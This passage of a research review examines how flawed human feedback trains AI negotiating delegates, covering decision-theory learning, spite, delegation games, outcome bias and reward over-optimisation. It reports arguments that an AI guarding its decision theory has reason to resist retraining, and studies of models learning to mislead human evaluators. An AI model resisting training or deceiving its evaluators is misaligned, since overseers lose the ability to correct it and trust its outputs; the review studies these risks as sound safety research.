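An overseer who sees how much money the agent gets bases the score only on that amount, so the agent uses its own decision theory to pursue a high score. If the money instead goes into a hidden investment and the overseer learns only which boxes the agent took, the score depends on the overseer's decision theory. An evidential overseer gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score even though it cannot affect the contents of the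 boxes. A causal overseer always gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes, so even an evidential agent takes both.

The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma between two delegates that are copies of one model. Suppose each principal gets 1 if both delegates cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one delegate defects, its principal gets 2 and the other principal loses 1. An evidential overseer who sees only their own delegate's choice assumes that the copy chose the same, and so scores cooperation at 1 and defection at 0. A causal overseer reasons that defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does. If both overseers reason causally, both delegates learn to defect and both principals get 0. Oesterheld's proofs do not strictly cover this case, because ordinary causal diagrams cannot represent the logical link between two runs of the same program. He describes two ways to extend the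 diagrams and expects his results to hold.

Oesterheld advises that if developers want people to settle questions of this kind, the overseer should assign the score before observing anything new about the world. He acknowledges that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow down learning. An overseer who gives naive feedback by counting breakdowns as zero also loses the chance to notice the mistake after seeing what a breakdown did.

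His model also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, which is not true of a naive overseer. It covers only a single decision by an agent that already has a picture of the world. He left open which decision theory, if any, describes real learning algorithms.

### What trial and error teaches

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) takes up that open question for one family of algorithms. It studies environments in which results depend on the agent's general policy as well as its action. In its example, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, so the car learns to be careful. Once many such cars are on the road, people learn that the cars always give way,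 and start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

Bell and colleagues studied agents that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such an agent settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy and the world is responding to it.

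A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability q, taking one box earns 10q on average and taking both earns 10q + 5. Taking both earns 5 more whatever q is, so an agent whose policy converges must end up always taking both. It then earns 5, while an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

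The threat game has the same structure. Once a threat has arrived, the payoff from conceding is 60 higher than the payoff from refusing, whatever the rate of refusal. As long as some threats keep arriving, an agent of this kind learns to concede, and threatening it then becomes worthwhile for more counterparts. This happens even though every payoff it learns from is accurate.

Some of these agents learn to play rock-paper-scissors optimally against an opponent who knows their policy, by choosing each move with equal probability. But when the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, simulated agents never settled on a policy and kept switching their favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. A developer who stopped training one of them would get whatever policy it had at the time. An agent can also keep a good habit if it stops exploring. If it always takes one box and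 never tries taking both, it never finds out that taking both pays more.

Bell and colleagues did not analyse policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each response directly and which developers commonly use for language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment with one of these methods on Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. The model faced disguised prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. In one, two market stall owners each chose whether to hold or slash their price. Most of the payoffs matched the copy example above, though in some prompts a lone defector received 10 instead of 2.

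For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses, scored each one by its average payoff against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. In a large group where 90 percent cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.8 and a defector 1.8. Training therefore favours defection, and keeps doing so as defection spreads, even though everyone earns 0 once all defect.

The effect extended beyond the games. When the experimenters asked which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory. Of its answers to 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 switched from evidential to causal and 2 switched the other way. The experimenters designed the setup to produce the effect with few resources, and they have no estimate of its size in commercial training, where the pressure could be much weaker and other training might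 override it.

Developers can change the incentive by rewarding the copies for their combined payoff. Two cooperators then earn 2 between them, a mixed pair earns 1 and two defectors earn 0. In the discussion of the experiment, one participant thought laboratories probably do this when they train teams of agents. This is much harder to arrange between rival developers, because each would have to reward its delegate for the other side's gains.

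### Why the lesson may persist

Experience can correct some strategic mistakes. For example, a delegate that underestimates p will see more breakdowns than it expected. A bad decision theory is harder to correct through experience, because people who disagree about the theory can agree about every fact. As Oesterheld points out, someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should already expect to find only $1,000, so finding it gives them no reason to reconsider.

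Developers also cannot count on the AI to welcome a better decision theory. *decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming* argues that an agent judges a proposed change to its decision theory by the theory it already has, and that under most theories it would disapprove of arbitrary changes. An agent that uses causal decision theory does not want to switch to evidential decision theory, and vice versa. If such an agent has goals that extend beyond training, and believes that training will make it worse at pursuing them, it has a reason to resist the training. The post adds that an AI with the right values could still do great damage if it had the wrong decision theory.

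An intent-aligned delegate might let its principal change its decision theory anyway. But it would sincerely advise against the change, and a principal who relies on its strategic advice could well agree. The theories themselves may also lead to some correction, since Oesterheld notes that both recommend switching to slightly different ones. A causal agent can see that becoming a reliable one-boxer today will cause future predictors to fill the box, but this gives it no reason to one-box when the prediction has already been made.

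How much this matters in bargaining depends on the counterpart. Copies of the same system can treat their own choices as strong evidence about each other's. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* finds no strong reason to expect AI systems in general to converge on procedures similar enough to coordinate on fair demands, so evidential reasoning may not help two delegates from different developers coordinate. It also points out that conditional commitments between programs that can read each other's code work for purely causal reasoners too. Teaching a delegate causal reasoning therefore does the most harm when its counterpart is a similar system whose code it cannot read.

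### Rewarding an agent for another's loss

Feedback can also teach a delegate to want its counterpart to lose. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as an intrinsic preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. Selecting agents by how they rank against the others they play can produce spite, because harming a competitor then improves an agent's position as reliably as doing well does.

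In the demand game, this can make a large difference even if the overseer knows every cost exactly. Suppose that training rewards a delegate with r₁ − αr₂, its own payoff minus a fraction α of its counterpart's, and that a breakdown costs each side 940. Demanding 60 then scores better than demanding 50 if p is below (10 + 10α)/(1,000 − 980α). This threshold is the original 1 percent when α is 0, about 3 percent when α is 0.5, and about 16 percent when α is 0.9, which is almost as high as for the overseer who ignored the cost of breakdown. When α is 1, only the difference between the two payoffs counts, so a breakdown that ruins both sides equally scores the same as an even split, and demanding 60 scores better unless breakdown is certain.

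The threat game is even more sensitive. Carrying out a threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 10 and the target's by 100, so a threatener trained on r₁ − αr₂ scores −10 + 100α for doing it. If α is above 0.1, the threatener gains from carrying out the threat even if it gets nothing in return. Refusal then no longer deters it, and it joins the share m of counterparts that threaten regardless. If m exceeds 40 percent, the target does better by always conceding than by always refusing.

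Macé and colleagues describe other routes to spite besides relative rewards. Training might favour spite because counterparts give way to an agent that plainly does not mind a costly fight. A model may also acquire a spiteful goal by imitating people who often retaliate when it does them no good, since their demonstrations fit such a goal. Overseers can miss a harsh disposition entirely if training never triggers it. For example, two agents may cooperate throughout training because each would punish a single defection forever. The punishment never occurs, so overseers never get a chance to penalise it.

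Spite is a motive, unlike the mistakes in the earlier games, so a spiteful delegate is misaligned unless its principal is spiteful too. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to last longer than other features of an agent's policy, because agents generally act to preserve their preferences.

Some of the remedies look easy to apply. Developers can select agents on their absolute scores, or tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in settings with several parties. For tournaments, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, having each play only against the other group, and ranking them only within their own. No entrant then competes for rank with anyone it meets, so it gains nothing from an opponent's loss. However, the tournament gives less information about a given set of entrants.

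Removing spite could make an agent easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, but they still think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. They have no good test for telling spite from justified punishment, and an overseer reading a transcript has the same difficulty.

### When the delegate's aims differ from the principal's

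In most of these games, the delegate wanted what was best for its principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) presents a framework in which the delegate's interests can differ from the principal's. In a *delegation game*, the agents make all the choices, and those choices determine one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the beach road. Each car's payoff depends on speed and comfort, and is higher on the motorway whatever the other car does. Both cars take the motorway, and their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. If the first car had shared its passenger's preferences, it would have taken the beach road, and the passengers would have got 4 and 6.

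Sourbut and colleagues measure four things separately. Two concern *control*: how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, and how much of the available payoff the agent obtains, given what the other agents do. The other two concern *cooperation*: how similar the agents' preferences are, and how well the agents avoid the losses that their separate interests would otherwise cause.

Formal proofs show that principals can do badly even with perfect control over their agents. In some games with a single equilibrium, the principals lose almost everything they could have had, although each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and responds perfectly to the other agent. In an invented prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 99 to each side and mutual defection is worth 1, while a lone defector gets 100 and leaves the other side with 0. Two faithful and competent agents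 both defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of 99. This supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's claim that intent alignment can leave damaging conflict in place, without assuming any error by the agents.

The two measures of control can also fail to reflect the effects of action-level feedback. In the threat game, a delegate that always concedes shares its principal's preferences and makes the best reply to each threat. It therefore scores perfectly on both measures, even though it attracts threats that a different policy would have prevented.

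Sourbut and colleagues also simulated randomly generated games, raising one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. Matching preferences mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. But random games need not resemble a bargaining crisis, and the researchers prove that in some games even tiny lapses by the agents can bring everyone close to the worst outcome. They also found capability much harder to estimate than alignment from watching agents play, because an observer rarely sees what else the agents could have achieved.

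The model by Sourbut and colleagues takes each principal's agent as given. In economic models of *strategic delegation*, a field for which they cite 1985 work by John Vickers, principals choose their agents based on how they expect the other side to respond. A principal can then gain by sending a delegate whose preferences differ from her own.

The game of Chicken shows why. If two faithful delegates play the random equilibrium described earlier, each principal gets −0.1 on average. Suppose one principal instead sends a delegate that wants to go ahead whatever happens, and the other side can see this. The other principal's faithful delegate yields, and the first principal gets 1, even though her delegate was willing to crash, which she would have hated. If both principals send such delegates, the delegates crash and each principal loses 10, so the choice of delegate is itself a game of Chicken.

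An overseer can unknowingly take the same risk that a principal may knowingly accept by choosing to send such a delegate. If the reckless delegate practices against faithful delegates that can see it is reckless, it wins every round. An overseer who scores delegates by results will then prefer it to one that shares the principal's fear of a crash.

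## Studies of how people judge strategic decisions

The models in the previous section assume that an overseer makes a particular mistake, such as counting a breakdown as zero. Experiments can show whether real people make such mistakes, and how badly. Most of the relevant experiments come from psychology and economics, and had participants split money or grade a doctor's decision rather than train a negotiator. A few recent experiments asked people to give feedback to an AI system, but on driving and route planning.

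### Unfair offers

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but most people do not. According to *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game*, which summarises hundreds of these games played in different countries over 30 years, proposers offer 40 to 50 percent on average. Responders usually accept offers above 40 percent, and about half reject offers below 30 percent.

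A low offer resembles a threat, because the responder must choose between a bad deal and a result that is worse for both sides. In the threat game in the previous section, action-level feedback always favoured conceding, because the overseer compared only the payoffs. Real overseers may also want to punish unfairness. If so, they could score a refusal highly without considering deterrence, and their feedback could make a delegate too firm instead of too soft.

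Refusing low offers can be a good policy. If half of responders reject $2 out of $10, a proposer who offers $2 earns $4 on average, while one whose offer of $4 is accepted earns $6. As with threats, refusing only works on proposers who know about the refusals and can still change their offer.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people respond differently when they know that an AI is learning from them. It analysed the choices of 213 people, who each accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. These people rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other 103 did, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The gap on unfair offers was fairly small, at about 0.36 standard deviations based on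 the reported statistics. In a second experiment, people also gave up money by rejecting unfair offers to train an AI that only others would meet.

People who change their behaviour while training an AI can also keep the change after the training ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), a set of five studies, found that people who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour when they came back to play again, even though the researchers had told them that their answers would no longer train anything.

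Rejecting a low offer makes sense if it teaches an AI proposer to make better ones. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants instead trained an AI responder, which would answer proposals from them or from other participants in a later session. Participants who expected to make proposals to this AI could earn the most by accepting every offer, since that paid more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on working out what would earn them the most. This is a problem for policy-level feedback, which depends on that kind of calculation.

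Kool had similarly said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants in the earlier studies "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and might just have followed their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked them about their motives.

Two things limit how far these results apply to a serious negotiation. First, the stakes in the 2023 experiment were tiny. The researchers paid participants 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $2 cost ten cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. Second, people's responses may depend on whether the proposer is a human or a computer. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that people reject far fewer unfair offers when they believe they are playing a computer, but Treiman and colleagues found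 no clear difference between AI and human proposers in their first experiment. These mixed findings make it hard to predict how an overseer would judge a hard bargain proposed by another company's AI.

### Trades that look unequal

An overseer who makes the fixed-pie error would rate a delegate lower for giving something up, even if the delegate got something more valuable in return. The evidence that people bargain this way is less direct. Some of it comes from a chip-trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026). Three players hold chips of different colours and take turns proposing trades. Each colour is worth a different amount to each player, and players know only their own values.

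Suppose red chips are worth 10 cents to Ann and 40 cents to Ben, and green chips are worth 50 cents to both. If Ann gives Ben seven reds for three greens, she gains 80 cents and he gains $1.30. Ben should refuse to trade three greens for three reds, though that looks more even, because he would lose 30 cents.

In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI help achieved only 54 percent of the available gains. The researchers attributed this to cautious trading and a fairness norm of swapping chips one for one. Players who believed that one player's gain must be another's loss might also trade this way, but so might players who were careful or preferred to swap equal numbers of chips. The game records trades but not what players believed about each other's values, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

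### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision more highly if it happened to turn out well. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles along with their results. The students rated decisions more highly when the results were good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The result was therefore no further evidence of whether the decision had been wise.

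The first of the five original experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692 people, with plans registered in advance. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants then read that the operation had succeeded, and others that it had failed. Both groups rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

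| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists the study by Aiyer and colleagues as the only replication of the 1988 paper and records it as successful. Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario, which may produce an unusually strong effect. They also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so their data cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

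Most participants thought it right to take the result into account. Only 44 said they should not, and even they rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. Because this group was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Instructing overseers to ignore results may therefore not be enough to stop results from affecting their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence that basketball coaches tend to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

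Overseers of a negotiation often don't know the odds, so they should learn something from results, but it is hard to give a rare disaster enough weight. Suppose an overseer uses the scale from the replication to score the demands for 50 and 60 units in the previous section. They give 1 to the safe demand for 50, 2 to a demand for 60 that succeeds, and −3, the lowest score on the scale, to a demand for 60 that ends in breakdown. If p is the chance of breakdown, demanding 60 scores 2 − 5p on average, which is more than 1 until p reaches 20 percent. But the principal is better off with 50 once p passes 1 percent, so between 1 and 20 percent the overseer teaches the AI to make the wrong demand.

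A theory from behavioural economics described by Chicago Booth holds that people overestimate extreme, rare outcomes. Whether overseers overestimate or neglect such a risk could depend on how developers present it. An overseer warned of a 1 percent chance of war may worry about it too much, while one who has read twenty peaceful transcripts may never think of war at all.

### Mistaken beliefs about the agent

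An overseer's preferences may reflect both what the overseer wants, as developers usually assume, and what the overseer thinks the AI can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that might slip. A labeler who wrongly assumes perfect driving will prefer a clip of the car taking the cliff road, and so teach an unreliable car to take it.

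They tested whether such beliefs affect preferences by showing one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that was harder to imitate safely, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

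The people who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the good driver. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the other group about 65 percent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers recruited 259 people, but after attention checks and balancing the groups they analysed 46 in each, using only answers given with extremely high confidence. The result shows that beliefs about the agent can change preferences, but it is weak evidence of how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

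Dandekar and colleagues argue that labelers should judge each action by what the agent will be able to do afterwards, not by what a perfect agent would do. They also prove that if a labeler misjudges this ability and so gets an action's long-run value wrong by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ (between 0 and 1) is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the labeler's error. The proof assumes that the labels contain no random error and that the agent obeys all of them.

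Simulations paired artificial labelers with agents that sometimes moved at random. In three of four cases, the agents did best when the labeler correctly judged how unreliable they were. In the fourth, where a tenth of the moves were random, the best labels came from a labeler that assumed the agent was perfect.

The same issue arises in bargaining, where a high opening demand can be a good move if the delegate knows when to back down. An overseer who has only seen skilled negotiators make such demands may reward a delegate for making them even when it lacks this skill.

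### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

An overseer can also be wrong about the situation. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested how this affects feedback with 211 people, most of them undergraduates. Participants helped an elf plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some of them that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not find out which was true.

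The participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to stop and plan again. The researchers measured how closely the resulting routes resembled the best ones for slippery ground. They also asked participants how likely Elfie was to slip, so they could estimate how much of the change in feedback came from the change in belief.

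On average, the instructions shifted the feedback by 0.46 standard deviations by changing participants' beliefs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 0.65. They shifted it by a further 0.48 standard deviations for pictures of grass and 0.66 for pictures of ice, which the change in measured belief did not explain. Some participants may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs, so the estimate of how much of the effect came through belief depends on their statistical model.

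There was no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback. This matters because asking an overseer for corrections instead of comparisons looks like an easy way to get better information. But a person who thinks the ground is slippery will correct a route for the same reason they would have voted against it.

A system that learns from this feedback could draw the wrong conclusion about what people want. If people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, the system may learn that they prefer longer routes. A delegate could similarly mistake an overseer's wrong forecast for a preference for firmness. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a system on the feedback they collected, and they gave people very different descriptions of the ground. Beliefs about a counterpart's resolve are usually vaguer and may affect feedback less.

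### Correcting the wrong step

Seeing results could correct some of these beliefs, but a negotiation may fail long after the decision that caused the failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people learn from delayed results in a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to use over seven minutes. Once a minute, they decided how many to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser made suggestions about defence and another about attack. Players saw their final score only when the game ended. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six test games.

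The timing of the defence affected scores most. Players tended to score higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, although the defensive adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and attacked later the next time, even though the timing of the attack had less effect on the score. In the researchers' regression, players who had attacked early were about 5.5 times as likely to change their attack timing as those who had attacked late, but with so few players, the plausible range for this ratio is 1.2 to about 25.

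Heavy losses also made players more defensive in general. They moved towards more cautious strategies after scores of −4 or worse than after scores of 4 or better, but there was no clear difference between smaller losses and smaller wins. Becoming more cautious was often a mistake, because the best defensive timing was among the riskier options.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they inferred the blame from players' actions. A player who delayed the attack may have wanted to keep aircraft back for defence, which is sensible even if it did not address the main problem. The experiment is better evidence that players changed the wrong thing than that they blamed the wrong adviser.

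An overseer reviewing a failed negotiation has a similar problem. Suppose a delegate makes an irrevocable demand early on, and the talks collapse later when it refuses a final compromise. The overseer may mark down the refusal, even though the earlier demand had left the delegate no choice. Training on that score would teach the delegate to stall or to phrase its refusals differently, but it would still be just as ready to make the irrevocable demand.

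### Recognising better help

People might still supervise a delegate well if they could tell good bargaining from bad. The main experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives some evidence on this. They put 243 people into 81 groups of three, and each group played the chip-trading game three times, with a different kind of AI help in each game. An adviser recommended a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A delegate made the move, and the player could not veto it. All three used the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

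When asked which AI they would use again, 44 percent of participants chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no AI. Yet groups did best when they had access to the delegate, achieving 8.4 percentage points more of the available gains than the earlier groups without AI. Groups with access to the coach achieved 2.6 points more, and those with access to the adviser 0.6 points more. The delegate's advantage is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for making three comparisons (p = 0.10), and because the groups without AI came from a separate study.

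The delegate proposed larger and more lopsided exchanges that left the other player better off. Advice may have helped so little because players often changed or ignored it. Players with an adviser sent its proposed offer unchanged only 71 percent of the time. Players with a coach stuck to their own draft offer 70 percent of the time, and to their own decision to accept or reject an offer 96 percent of the time, even when the coach recommended something else. Zhu and colleagues think these edits and refusals filtered out valuable but complicated offers. If people score offers the way they edited them, their feedback would train a model to stop making those offers.

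But the players' preferences may have been reasonable. The researchers deliberately did not tell them how well the AI played, and each player tried each kind of help in only one game. In the games where a delegate was available, players who never let it make a proposal gained slightly more on average than those who did, perhaps because other people's delegates made them generous offers. Players chose whether to delegate, so this comparison may partly reflect differences between the people. Still, it shows that a kind of help can be better for the group without being better for the person who decides whether to use it.

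### An experiment on threats and commitments

None of these experiments asked people to score an AI system's reply to a threat or its decision to commit itself to a demand. Treiman and colleagues came closest, but their participants trained an AI responder by example and did not rate its replies. Crisis-game studies compare the moves that human experts and language models choose, and choosing a move is also a different task from scoring someone else's.

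A direct test could use the demand game and the threat game from the previous section, because the best policy in each is known. Participants would act as overseers and choose the better of two replies by a delegate. The researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

- The first group sees only the two replies.
- The second also sees how each negotiation ended.
- The third sees what happened to delegates that gave each reply in a hundred negotiations, including how many threats they attracted.
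- The fourth sees only the replies, but reads beforehand how often breakdowns happen and what they cost.

The researchers would then vary the chance of breakdown and the share of counterparts that carry out threats regardless, and find where each group changes its preference. Preferences should change at a 1 percent chance of breakdown in the demand game and at a 40 percent share of such counterparts in the threat game. If the first group still prefers refusal when that share is well above 40 percent, action-level feedback from real people makes delegates too firm, the opposite of what the payoffs alone would predict.

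Participants should also estimate how likely each reply is to cause a breakdown and say how much the principal would mind one, since errors in these two judgments need different remedies. The researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.36 standard deviations in the first ultimatum experiment. They should include some experienced negotiators, since participants in the experiments described here were mostly students or volunteers recruited online, and practice at bargaining may remove some of these errors.

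## Experiments that train models on flawed feedback

The experiments in the previous section recorded people's mistakes, but most did not train a model on the results. Training removes some mistakes and makes others worse, depending mainly on whether different overseers make the same mistake.

### Random errors and shared errors

An overseer's score for a response has three parts:

observed reward = true reward + bias + noise

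*Noise* is error that varies at random from one rating to the next, for example because an overseer was tired or misread a line. *Bias* is error that recurs whenever overseers rate the same kind of response. Averaging many ratings reduces noise but not bias. If ratings of a negotiating strategy miss its true value by about 100 units at random, the average of 10,000 such ratings will typically miss by about 1 unit. But in the demand game, with a 5 percent chance of breakdown, overseers who count a breakdown as zero overvalue the demand for 60 by 47 units, however many overseers the developer hires.

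If a third of comparison labels are flipped at random, the better response is still preferred two-thirds of the time, so a reward model trained on enough labels will rank it higher, though by a smaller margin than with accurate labels. If most overseers make the same mistake and prefer the worse response, the reward model will rank that response higher, and more labels will make the ranking more stable.

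Training then amplifies the bias. A simple example is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one in ten of a delegate's drafts demands 60 and the others demand 50. The biased overseers score a demand for 60 at 57, though its true value is 10, and correctly score a demand for 50 at 50. The developer keeps a demand for 60 unless all n drafts demand 50, so the probability of keeping one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which rises with n.

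| Drafts (n) | Chance of keeping a demand for 60 | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 34% | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| 16 | 81% | 55.7 | 17.4 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 57.0 | 10.0 |

A developer who watches only the scores will think the delegate is improving. If the overseers ranked the two demands correctly, choosing the best of 16 drafts would instead produce a demand for 50 almost every time. Whether selection makes the delegate better or worse depends on which demand the overseers prefer.

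Noise can also do harm if there are too few labels. A reward model trained on a small sample picks up chance patterns in that sample, and optimisation can exploit those patterns as it exploits bias. The developer can remove these patterns, but not bias, by collecting more labels.

### Reward over-optimisation

*Reward over-optimisation* happens when further training raises a model's score but lowers the quality that developers care about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how it develops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a language model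 against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

The researchers measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward was close to

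d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the chosen responses are no better than the original model's. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also fitted a later experiment with n up to 60,000.

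Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not bring the peak much closer. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. Noise alone would not cause this fall, because they show that if the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would raise the gold reward less than the proxy predicted, but would never lower it. A proxy trained on data in which longer answers were consistently better, however, may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where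 it helps. Similarly, if overseers preferred slightly firm replies to timid ones, a reward model for bargaining could give its highest scores to extreme demands that the overseers might never have approved.

Developers can try to prevent this by collecting fresh labels on the model's new responses and retraining the reward model. Dividing the training into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward under Gao and colleagues' formula, as long as α and β stay the same from round to round. Fresh labels help when the reward model gives a high score to something the overseers would recognise as bad, but if the overseers themselves approve of extreme demands, their new labels will repeat the mistake.

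Some training methods fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

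*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, M. In its theory, the gain over the original model is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimisation risks making the model worse. Extra data has sharply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 percent.

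They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that any amount of optimisation achieved. With the smallest proxy and accurate labels, the formula explained 99 percent of the variation in this peak. When they reversed 33.6 percent of the labels at random, it still explained about 95 percent. So a reward model can learn when a third of the labels are wrong, if the errors are random.

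These experiments leave out the errors that matter most for naive feedback. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, apart from the noise that Aouad and colleagues added, so over-optimisation comes from the proxy's failure to learn them perfectly. Gao and colleagues give the assumption of correct labels as their main limitation, because real labelers may choose responses that only appear to match what they want. Aouad and colleagues mention combining several reward models as a partial remedy for over-optimisation, but this would not solve the problem of mistaken labels. Developers can identify unreliable scores by checking where the models' scores differ, but models trained on the same overseers' labels will tend to give similar scores when the overseers share a mistake.

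### Learning to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to test whether training a model on flawed rewards makes its wrong answers harder to spot. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers could check whether the model's answers were correct in both tasks.

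For the questions, the researchers trained one model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

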